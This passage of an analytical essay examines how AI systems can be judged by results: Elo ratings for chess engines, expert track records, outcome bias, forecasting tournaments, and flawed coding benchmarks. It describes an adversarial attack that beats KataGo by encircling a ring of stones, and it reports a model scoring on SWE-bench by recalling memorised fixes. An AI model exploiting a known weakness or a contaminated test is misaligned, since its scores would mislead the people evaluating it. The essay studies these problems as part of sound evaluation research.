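Yudkowsky measures how unlikely a result is by its *optimisation power*. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how well they meet the goal and find the share that are at least as good as the one reached. If $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes and $x$ is the outcome reached, the optimisation power is

$$-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes in }\Omega\text{ at least as good as }x}{\text{number of outcomes in }\Omega}$$

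bits. A result in the best 1 of 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least as good. For the pinball, nearly every path leads to the hole, so the share is close to 1 and the measure is close to 0 bits.

The figure depends heavily on which outcomes are counted. If you choose the best of 1,024 houses, your choice counts as 10 bits. If the estate agent adds another 1,024 houses, all ruins you would never consider, the same choice counts as 11 bits, although you have done nothing extra.

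Counting outcomes also treats them as equally likely. If they aren't, or if there are infinitely many, somebody has to say how likely each would be without any effort to reach the goal. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem for a one-in-a-million solution, which is worth 19.9 bits. Finding a solution at least that good is supposed to take a million random tries, but it isn't clear what counts as a random try.

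Even with an agreed set, bits measure how rare a good result is, not how hard it is to find. One reader compared two tasks for a program. The first is to output 10 million zeros and ones so that no two neighbouring digits differ. Only two outputs succeed, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, but a beginner could write the program. The second is to output a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs succeed, so success is worth fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern immediately, and that somebody trying outputs at random would find it harder than the second. He may be right, but then bits don't measure difficulty for any particular solver.

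A task can also be too small to show what a system can do. An AI system whose only goal is to stop a fair coin from landing heads on the next flip can score at most one bit, even if it could take over a galaxy to make sure. If a system solves the same puzzle a hundred times, adding up the bits makes it look a hundred times as powerful as it did after solving it once. A reader suggested averaging the bits over occasions instead.

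Success can come from resources as well as intelligence. If the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he can achieve results that Einstein couldn't, but he is no cleverer than before. One reader suggested moving an agent to a new environment, where its wealth may change but its intelligence shouldn't. In practice, evaluators can give every candidate the same resources.

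### Letting players rank one another

Chess players start with equal resources and try to stop each other from succeeding. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that turns their results into numbers. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 0.64, a lead of 200 predicts 0.76 and a lead of 400 predicts about 0.91.

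After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S-E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ limits how far one game can move the rating. With $K=10$, a player who is 200 points ahead gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. Ratings therefore tend to fall when they are too high and rise when they are too low.

None of this requires anybody to judge a move, so the system works as well for programs as for people. Stefan Pohl (2026) tests chess programs by playing each one 3,000 times against the latest official version of Stockfish, which takes about five days. Here is how some older versions did against Stockfish 19:

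| Version | Date | Score against Stockfish 19 | Games drawn | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | 36.9% | 58.4% | 94 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | 41.6% | 63.4% | 59 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 45.8% | 64.9% | 30 |

In 3,000 games against Stockfish 18, Stockfish 19 won about 650, lost about 400 and drew the rest. A person who watched a few of the games probably couldn't tell which program was better, but the difference is clear over the whole match. The Stockfish team reports a larger gain from its own tests than this match shows, of up to 44 rating points. Rating gaps depend partly on the conditions, such as how long the programs have to calculate.

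If two programs both beat every human in every game, their results against humans can't show which program is stronger. To find out, the programs have to play each other or other opponents of similar strength.

Contests between programs, however, show which program is stronger but not how a human would do against either. Only differences in rating affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of them. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and rates the other programs relative to it. He says that there are no "realistic" human ratings for chess programs now that they are superhuman, and calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion.

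The organisers also have to keep the task hard enough. According to the African Chess Confederation, the best programs became so good that the Top Chess Engine Championship, their main competition, could separate them only by using openings that give one side a big advantage. The programs take turns playing the favoured side, but if the advantage is too big, each wins with it and the pair of games doesn't show which program is better. In Pohl's 27,000 games, White won 9,835 and Black won 40.

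These openings do produce decisive results. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, 59 to 41 over 100 games in 2026, which corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points. Chessdom describes Reckless's style as aggressive and unconventional. A human judge might reward or punish that style, but it has no bearing on how a chess game is scored.

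The rules of chess specify exactly when a game is over and who has won, so an expert has much less to judge. Medicine has no such rules, so if two doctors recommend different medicines, somebody has to treat patients and see who recovers to find out which recommendation was better.

### When one number isn't enough

The formula lets us predict games that nobody has played. Suppose A is 200 points above B, B is 200 above C and C is 200 above D. Then A is 600 points above D and should score 0.97 against D. This assumes that advantages add up, which doesn't hold if A's style suits D.

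In Rock-Paper-Scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the other. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. If each pair meets equally often, all three players get the same Elo rating. If the rock player mostly faces the scissors player, the rock player's rating rises. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo has a unique set of ratings to settle on even for games like this, but that these ratings can depend on how often each pair of players meets. A rating's stability therefore doesn't prove that it measures a single ability.

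Elo ratings can also hide who beats whom. Suppose A scores 80% against B, and C scores 60% against both. If every pair meets equally often, A and C each average 60% and get the same rating, even though C has the better score when they play each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a similar example and reports that researchers have found cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, among Go programs and in human chess.

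Cycles may be less of a problem among the best players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier research that pictured many real games as spinning tops, with skill as the height and the number of cycles as the width. In these games, middling players form many cycles, weak players form few, and the best players form even fewer. If chess has this shape, Pohl's ranking of the strongest programs is probably more reliable than a similar ranking of club players.

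### From a track record to an unchecked answer

Ratings describe finished games, but people usually want to know whether to trust an answer before they can see the result. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence.

Novices have difficulty judging how often an expert has been right because they don't know the right answers themselves. Goldman argues that whether a novice can assess a claim depends on when they try. He gives the example of a claim made in 2000 that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anybody in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up.

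If somebody repeatedly makes claims that novices can't assess at the time, and the claims turn out to be true, the novices can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they don't know what it is. This answers Socrates' worry that only a physician can recognise a physician, since patients can see whether people who take a medicine recover sooner than people who don't. Similarly, people who don't understand air conditioning can tell whether a repair has worked.

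Goldman emphasises that many such successes can't be lucky guesses. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had an unlimited number of procedures to choose from. In terms of optimisation power, such successes hit narrow targets.

He then extends the inference to experts whose records the novice hasn't seen. If people with good records train others, the trainees probably have similar knowledge, although some experts teach better than others or have stricter standards. Experts with good records can also vouch for their colleagues.

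Agreement between experts adds less than it seems to. Let $H$ be a claim, and suppose that X and Y both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the odds that $H$ is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for the two people's beliefs. If X is right 80% of the time, the first fraction is $0.8/0.2=4$, which raises even odds to a probability of 80%. If Y is equally good and their errors are independent, the second fraction is also 4 and the probability rises to 94%. But if Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong, the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. A guru with a thousand blind followers is still one witness, and so is an AI system with a thousand identical copies.

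Goldman doesn't claim that track records settle every disagreement. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often two rival expert witnesses have been right, and many experts have no track record that a novice could check.

### When a record carries over

Eclipse prediction is the easiest case for Goldman because each new question is so much like the old ones. An astronomer who has predicted fifty eclipses correctly will probably be right about the next. An AI system's record in mathematics is weaker evidence of how good its advice on a career or a treaty will be.

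The checked answers alone don't determine a system's overall accuracy. Suppose we can check 60% of its answers and 95% of those are right. The checked answers then contribute $0.6\times0.95=0.57$ to its overall accuracy. The other 40% could all be wrong or all be right, so the total could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. To narrow that range, we have to assume that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones, and it may take an expert to judge whether they do.

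Resemblance can mislead even within one game. Top professionals normally can't beat the Go programs KataGo and Leela Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses. It learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat both programs with it. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

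Go programs had earned their records against opponents who weren't looking for this weakness. KataGo's developer later trained it on positions from such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker using a larger ring still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo examined more than 65,000 positions per move. A long record of wins is therefore good evidence about games against similar opponents, but much weaker evidence about games against an opponent who has studied how to beat the program. Games exposed the weakness, though, so this is a reason to vary the opponents rather than return to expert grades.

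In AI systems more generally, ability may plausibly spread from mathematics and code to tasks that are harder to check. Noticing that the third step of a proof doesn't follow is similar to noticing that a paragraph of a legal opinion doesn't follow, so a system that gets better at one may get better at the other. But training on problems with checkable answers rewards only what affects those answers. It doesn't reward tact, for example, because tact doesn't make a proof more correct. This is partly why Wei expects AI's abilities to be jagged.

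Recent evidence for a wide spread of ability is mixed. OpenAI's GDPval study found models approaching experts in many occupations that have little to do with mathematics or code. However, the two AI coding agents in the experiment by Goldfarb and colleagues agreed poorly with experts about news sources. The automated judge given expert guidance did much better, so the agents may have lacked information about what the experts wanted rather than the ability to apply it.

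Both studies also measured success by expert judgement. This is hard to avoid, because the less checkable tasks are the ones for which results aren't available. So somebody who doubts that experts can judge a superhuman system can't use such studies to show that its record in mathematics carries over to these tasks. A system that also succeeds at code, chess and weather forecasting has shown that it isn't limited to one narrow task, but people can find out who was right in all of these fields, so its record still leaves open how well it does where they can't.

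Researchers could partly get round this by choosing questions that look uncheckable to the system's developers but have answers that somebody else can check. They could train one copy of a model on mathematics and code, leave another without that training, and ask both to diagnose old medical cases from the notes made at the first visit. The patients' later histories, which neither copy has seen, would show whether the extra training had helped. A positive result would give more reason to trust the system on new patients. It would give less reason to trust the system on whether a treatment was worth its side effects, because no later history records the answer.

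## Luck, delay and missing evidence in judging by results

Premise 5 of the argument for outcome tests is that we can obtain results in sufficient number, soon enough and safely. One result isn't enough, because good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has made him give up work. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. If we take these figures at face value, a man who has the operation will live on average to the age of

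$$0.92\times70+0.08\times55=68.8,$$

nearly four years longer than he would without it. His physician decides to go ahead. If the man dies, this was still a reasonable decision, because the physician had already allowed for the 8%.

*Outcome bias* means rating a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a physician's decision to operate and other cases like it. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had taken it into account in their ratings.

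Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person read only one version. The gap between success and failure was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it was 0.64 even among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man could take $200 for sure or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

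It is sometimes reasonable to consider results when judging a decision. If we hear only that a space shuttle has exploded, Baron and Hershey say, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision, because we don't know what the engineers knew. The students didn't have this reason to consider the outcome, since they had all the information that the decision-maker had. So outcome bias is mainly a problem for judges who already understand the decision. A judge who knows much less than the system does can reasonably learn from its results, but needs more than one result.

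### Judging the plan instead

A judge who understands the decision can rate the plan and ignore the result. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Plans or Outcomes*, studied when people do this. In their maze search task, people watch an agent look for a hidden goal and then rate its intelligence. They can base the rating on the outcome, meaning how well the agent did, or on its planning, meaning how close its moves came to an ideal planner's, even if it was unlucky.

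For example, a maze might have two rooms at the same distance from the entrance, one with six dark squares and the other with four. A treat is equally likely to be on any of the ten. The better plan is to try the room with six first, but this fails 40% of the time.

In three experiments by Kryven and colleagues, participants used both plans and outcomes as signs of intelligence. They judged the plan even when they hadn't seen the outcome. The weight they gave to each was related to their cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers concluded that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental capacity, and rely on the outcome when they are short of either.

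An earlier version of the work, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues' *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), indicates the size of the difference. People rated a cartoon mouse from 1 to 5. In the laboratory, 12 participants gave mice that searched in the best order 4.7 when the mice were lucky and 4.6 when they weren't. In a test with 30 people online, half the films ended before the mouse had found the treat. Of these participants, 19 rated the plan and cared little about luck. The others rated well-planned searches about 1.5 points higher when the mouse was lucky, and didn't distinguish good choices from bad ones on the unfinished films. In her thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven reports that people who were better at planning were more likely to judge others by their plans.

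This supports the view that a capable judge can learn more from a plan than from a result. Suppose two mice are in separate copies of the two-room maze, and one starts with the larger room while the other starts with the smaller. A judge who understands the maze can tell after the first move which mouse planned better. If a judge sees only whether each mouse found the treat in its first room, that judge will rank them correctly 36% of the time and wrongly 16% of the time. The mice will get the same result the other 48% of the time.

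The maze experiments don't show that people can judge plans better than those they could make themselves. The mazes were simple enough for many viewers to work out a good route, and the experiments measured how intelligent the agents seemed to them. Judging a plan is a test of recognition, so it is limited by what the judge can recognize as good.

The lucky mice in the 2016 study illustrate this. To make a mouse look lucky, the researchers gave it correct information about where the treat was. Viewers who assumed that the mouse couldn't know this thought it had guessed, and the laboratory participants rated such mice only 3.9. A mouse that really knew something its judges didn't would have made the same moves and got the same rating. But if it went straight to the treat in maze after maze, the judges could no longer attribute its success to luck.

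### How many results are enough

How many mazes this takes depends on how much better than chance the candidate is. Suppose someone claims to predict yes-or-no events and we want to know whether they can beat a coin. We want a coin to have only a 5% chance of passing our test, and a real predictor to have an 80% chance. If the real predictor is right with probability $p$, the number of independent predictions we need is about

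$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.5+0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and the 80%. For a predictor who is right 60% of the time, $n$ is about 153 and the pass mark is about 87 correct answers. For one who is right 55% of the time, $n$ is about 617. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of predictions needed, so an advantage of one percentage point requires more than 15,000.

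A chess program can play thousands of games in a week, but a finance minister makes few decisions about interest on the national debt. Predictions also have to be independent to count as separate evidence. If 150 predictions consist of 15 groups of ten, and all ten in a group depend on whether the same country has a recession, they may provide little more evidence than 15 independent predictions.

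Picking the best record out of many makes the problem worse. The chance of guessing ten yes-or-no events correctly is 1 in 1,024, so among 1,000 people who guess at random, we should expect about one perfect score. Now suppose that one of the 1,000 is an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert has a 35% chance of a perfect score, so someone with a perfect score is probably a lucky guesser and has only a 26% chance of being the expert. The remedy is to test that person on ten new questions. If they get all of those right too, the chance that they are the expert rises above 99%.

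According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one of the developers behind Preseen, a forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. At fair odds, a bettor has at most about a one in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money by that much. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and if a million people tried for such a win at fair odds, up to 18 would be expected to succeed. The developer may well be skilled, but his results over the next seven months would be better evidence of skill than this return.

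### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting suits outcome tests because whether an event happens doesn't depend on whether anybody believed the forecast. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the score is $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

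If the event's real probability is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can reduce only the first part, by making $p$ as close to $q$ as possible, so the best strategy is to be honest. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same for every forecaster.

The formula also shows why luck matters so much. Suppose the real chance of rain is 70%, and Anna says 70% while Ben says 60%. Anna's expected score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.22. Ben will still do better whenever it stays dry, which is 30% of the time. If every question were like this one, it would take about 520 questions to identify Anna as the better forecaster, by the same standards as before. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation in which a perfect forecaster would lose a 50-question tournament to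 a noisy one 24% of the time.

### AI systems against skilled forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus asked the bots 297 questions and the professionals 99 of those. It chose ten bots for the bot team by their results on the questions that the professionals didn't answer. This works like giving the lucky guesser new questions, because the bot team's good luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the 99 that the professionals answered.

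*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for six seasons. A score of zero would mean the bots and the professionals did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
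| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have clearly improved since 2025, when they lost by 20 points over 93 questions. Which team is better now is much less clear, because if the two were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The four best individual forecasters that season were all human.

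The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been nearly five points better or the bots more than two points better. Metaculus rightly warns against calling this a tie. Reducing the margin of error to one point either way would take about 1,300 shared questions, if scores kept varying as much. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than four years, and the bots would change during that time.

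The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about unusual events.

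Systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of their database questions have resolved, which usually takes about ten days, and on the main one after 50 days. Early results can be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved.

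Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to look for faults, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and *Not So Fast* argues that every claim of parity compares new AI systems with old human results. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the statistical adjustment it uses to account for the time gap becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

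A superforecaster quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises the problem of the 1,000 guessers, which is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each independently has a 5% chance of ranking above them through luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

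Another objection is that AI systems can see the market price when they answer a market question. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none of the 527 demonstrably did better. Credit for a good score on these questions may therefore belong partly to the people who set the price.

Still, the best AI systems now seem to be about as good as the best people at forecasts that resolve within a few months. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. No expert had to follow how the systems reached their forecasts to judge the results, so outcome tests can work at this level. But it took hundreds of questions to show that the best systems and the best people are close, and it would take many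 more to show which are ahead.

### Results that come too late

The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved by the end of May, but the results of many important plans take far longer to arrive. If a government follows an AI system's advice on how to teach reading, it may have to wait 20 years to see how the pupils do at work. Evaluators who needed 153 such results would have to start trials in 153 separate school systems at once to get them all in 20 years, and by then the system that gave the advice would be obsolete.

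A record on short questions doesn't fully make up for this, since distant events are harder to predict. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody knows how far this advantage extends. Evaluators can also use an early sign of success, such as the pupils' reading scores after a year, but this is a proxy for the result they care about.

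Developers can also save time by testing AI systems on past events. They give a system only the information that was available before an event and ask it what will happen. People can't be tested properly this way, because they can't forget who won an election. But it is difficult to keep later information out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers estimated that leaked information affected 1.65% of its search results. The leak could be harmless, but the scores differ by only 0.003, so even a small effect could matter. The system's live test covered only 64 markets, which its developers said was too few to show whether it forecast better or worse than the market.

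Testing systems on past questions also brings back the problem of picking winners. Developers who try 1,000 versions of a system on the same questions will probably keep one that suits those questions by luck. They need to set some questions aside and test the final version on them once.

### Results that do harm

Some failures are too serious for us to estimate their rate through repeated trials. Suppose a plan has gone well in $n$ independent trials. If it fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. So to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, we need about 3,000 trials without a failure. That is reasonable for a phone app but unreasonable for a new way to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, because if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, we would expect the test to cause about three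 disasters.

Results can also be falsely reassuring when failures are rare. Baron and Hershey describe a study in which nurses read about another nurse's mistake, such as leaving a patient's bed rail down, and held that nurse more responsible if the patient then fell out of bed. Suppose patients fall on one such night in 200. If a nurse leaves the rail down for ten nights, there is a 95% chance that no patient falls, and a ward that waits for an accident would then miss the mistake. A supervisor who knows what the rail is for can object on the first night.

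This is a strong case for expert judgement, but it requires an expert who can see the danger. Engineers can rely less on that expert by testing the parts of a plan that can fail without doing much harm. If each of two cooling pumps fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million uses. The pumps' failure rates come from an outcome test, but the assumption of independence usually comes from an expert. If the expert hasn't noticed that one flood would stop both pumps, the figure of one in a million is far too low.

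### Results that nobody sees

Evidence can also be missing because of what people did with the advice. In Manheim's example of cancers that only the system can detect on the scans, the results exist, but the hospital has to collect them.

Suppose doctors pass 10,000 scans as healthy and the system flags 100 of them. Two years later, the hospital scans everybody again and finds tumours in 60 of the 100 people the system flagged and in 40 of the other 9,900. The rates are 60% and 0.4%, so the system clearly detected something that predicts tumours.

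The hospital also has to scan the people the system didn't flag, or a random sample of them, because otherwise it can't tell whether 60 tumours in 100 people is unusual. The doctors who read the second scans shouldn't know whom the system flagged, or they may look harder at those people's scans. The comparison may still be unfair to the system, because a cancer that takes five years to become visible will count as a false alarm if the second scans are done after two.

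Follow-up doesn't solve the problem when the system recommends a treatment and the doctors refuse to give it. Suppose the system advises on 1,000 patients and the doctors agree with its advice for 800 of them, of whom 560 recover. We can't tell from these recoveries whether the system or the doctors are better, because both chose the same treatment. Any difference between them lies in the other 200 cases. The doctors use their own treatment in those cases and 100 patients recover, so their overall recovery rate is 66%.

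We don't know how many of the 200 would have recovered on the system's treatment. Following the system every time would have given a recovery rate of 56% if none would have, and 76% if all would have. From the hospital's records, the system could be anywhere from ten points worse than the doctors to ten points better, and more records of the same kind won't narrow that range.

A randomised trial can show whether the doctors or the system choose better treatments. Whenever they disagree, the hospital tosses a coin to decide whose treatment the patient gets. If the system's treatment cures 70% of these patients and the doctors' cures 50%, about 74 patients in each group will usually be enough to show the difference, so 200 disagreements would be sufficient. If the system's treatment cures only 55%, each group needs about 1,230 patients. If they disagree in one case in five, the hospital would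 have to see more than 12,000 patients to find that many disagreements.

Without a trial, researchers could look for doctors who happened to give the treatment the system would have chosen. But doctors often give unusual treatments to patients who are unusually ill, so the treatment might not be the cause of a poor recovery rate.

Advice on public policy has the same gap. Suppose an AI system predicts what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. If the city doesn't, nobody can score the prediction. Prediction markets return people's money in such cases. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the article. They have probably improved since, but their good record on ordinary questions is only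 weak evidence that they can predict the effects of a decision.

Randomised trials also need the doctors' cooperation. Doctors will usually assign treatments at random only if they are unsure which is better, and few would agree to it if they thought one was dangerous. They may be more willing when the usual treatments have already failed, or when the system's recommendations have done better than doctors' choices in earlier trials over milder disagreements. Until then, the treatments that doctors are most certain are wrong will stay untested, and these may include some of the system's best recommendations if its judgement is better than theirs.

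## When the result that is checked is not the one intended

A hospital that runs the trial still has to decide what counts as a recovery. If it counts everyone who goes home within a week, it will rate a treatment highly even if those patients are ill again a month later. Going home early is a *proxy*, a measurable result that stands in for the one people care about. Most outcome tests use a proxy because the results people care about are usually slow, expensive or vague. So premise 4, that results do not depend on whether a judge understands the answer, is true only once somebody has chosen which result to measure, and deciding whether that result fits the purpose takes judgement.

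A check based on a proxy can fail good answers and pass bad ones, and these errors may not affect the total score. Suppose half of a system's programs work, and the tests fail a fifth of the working programs and pass a fifth of the broken ones. The system's score is then $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$, which matches the true share of working programs even though one verdict in five is wrong. Somebody has to look at the individual verdicts to find the errors.

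### Correct programs that fail the tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, someone had reported a problem, and a programmer had fixed it and written tests for the fix. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its version of the code passes the programmer's tests, which it doesn't see, and some older tests that check that everything else still works.

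But the programmer wrote the tests with one fix in mind, and a different fix may be just as good. OpenAI knew about this in 2024, when it had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three software engineers. It kept 500 that seemed fair and called them SWE-bench Verified, and other developers adopted the score as a standard measure of progress.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or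 impossible to solve.

In 35.5% of the 138, the tests depended on details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, but the AI system hadn't been told to use that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description didn't mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

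OpenAI audited only problems that a model had found difficult, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole test. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed, and a programmer who did exactly what every description asked might score only about 84%.

This makes very high scores suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's later releases. OpenAI then tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, which were presumably in their training data. A model could therefore score higher because more of the test was in its training data, without being any better at repairing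 software.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test too.

### Programs that pass but aren't good enough

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether an AI agent's code could pass tests without being ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of its submissions and found that the projects could not have used any of them as they were.

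Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original task took. METR calls this estimate very rough, and the reviewers weren't the people who ran the projects.

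METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with better judges. Four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models; 265 of these changes had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell the reviewers who had written each change.

The maintainers knew the software well, yet they accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which their own projects had already adopted. This recalls the disagreements between the NeurIPS committees. To allow for it, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. METR concludes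 that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment is fair only if the maintainers were equally strict with people and machines. METR admits that the maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes. If they judged those more leniently, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally get comments and can try again, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. Newer models may also do better.

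The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Those changes should clearly have failed the tests. The maintainers rejected others because the code was badly written, and it is less obvious that those should have failed. Untidy code may do no harm until somebody has to alter it years later. The maintainers are predicting that harm from experience, so their approval is also a proxy. METR says such standards might matter less when AI systems do most of the programming, though it thinks this somewhat unlikely.

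METR's maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid changes for only one of the 27. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit. With so few problems, the true share could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's engineers were checking whether a correct program could fail the tests, rather than whether the programs that did fail were correct, as the maintainers did.

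A test that wrongly rejects correct programs doesn't change the result for a program that is wrong anyway. As systems improve, more of the programs that fail will be correct, so the same flaws will distort the results more. In Manheim's example, the grandmasters' grades stopped being reliable for the same reason.

### An answer key with errors in two problems out of five

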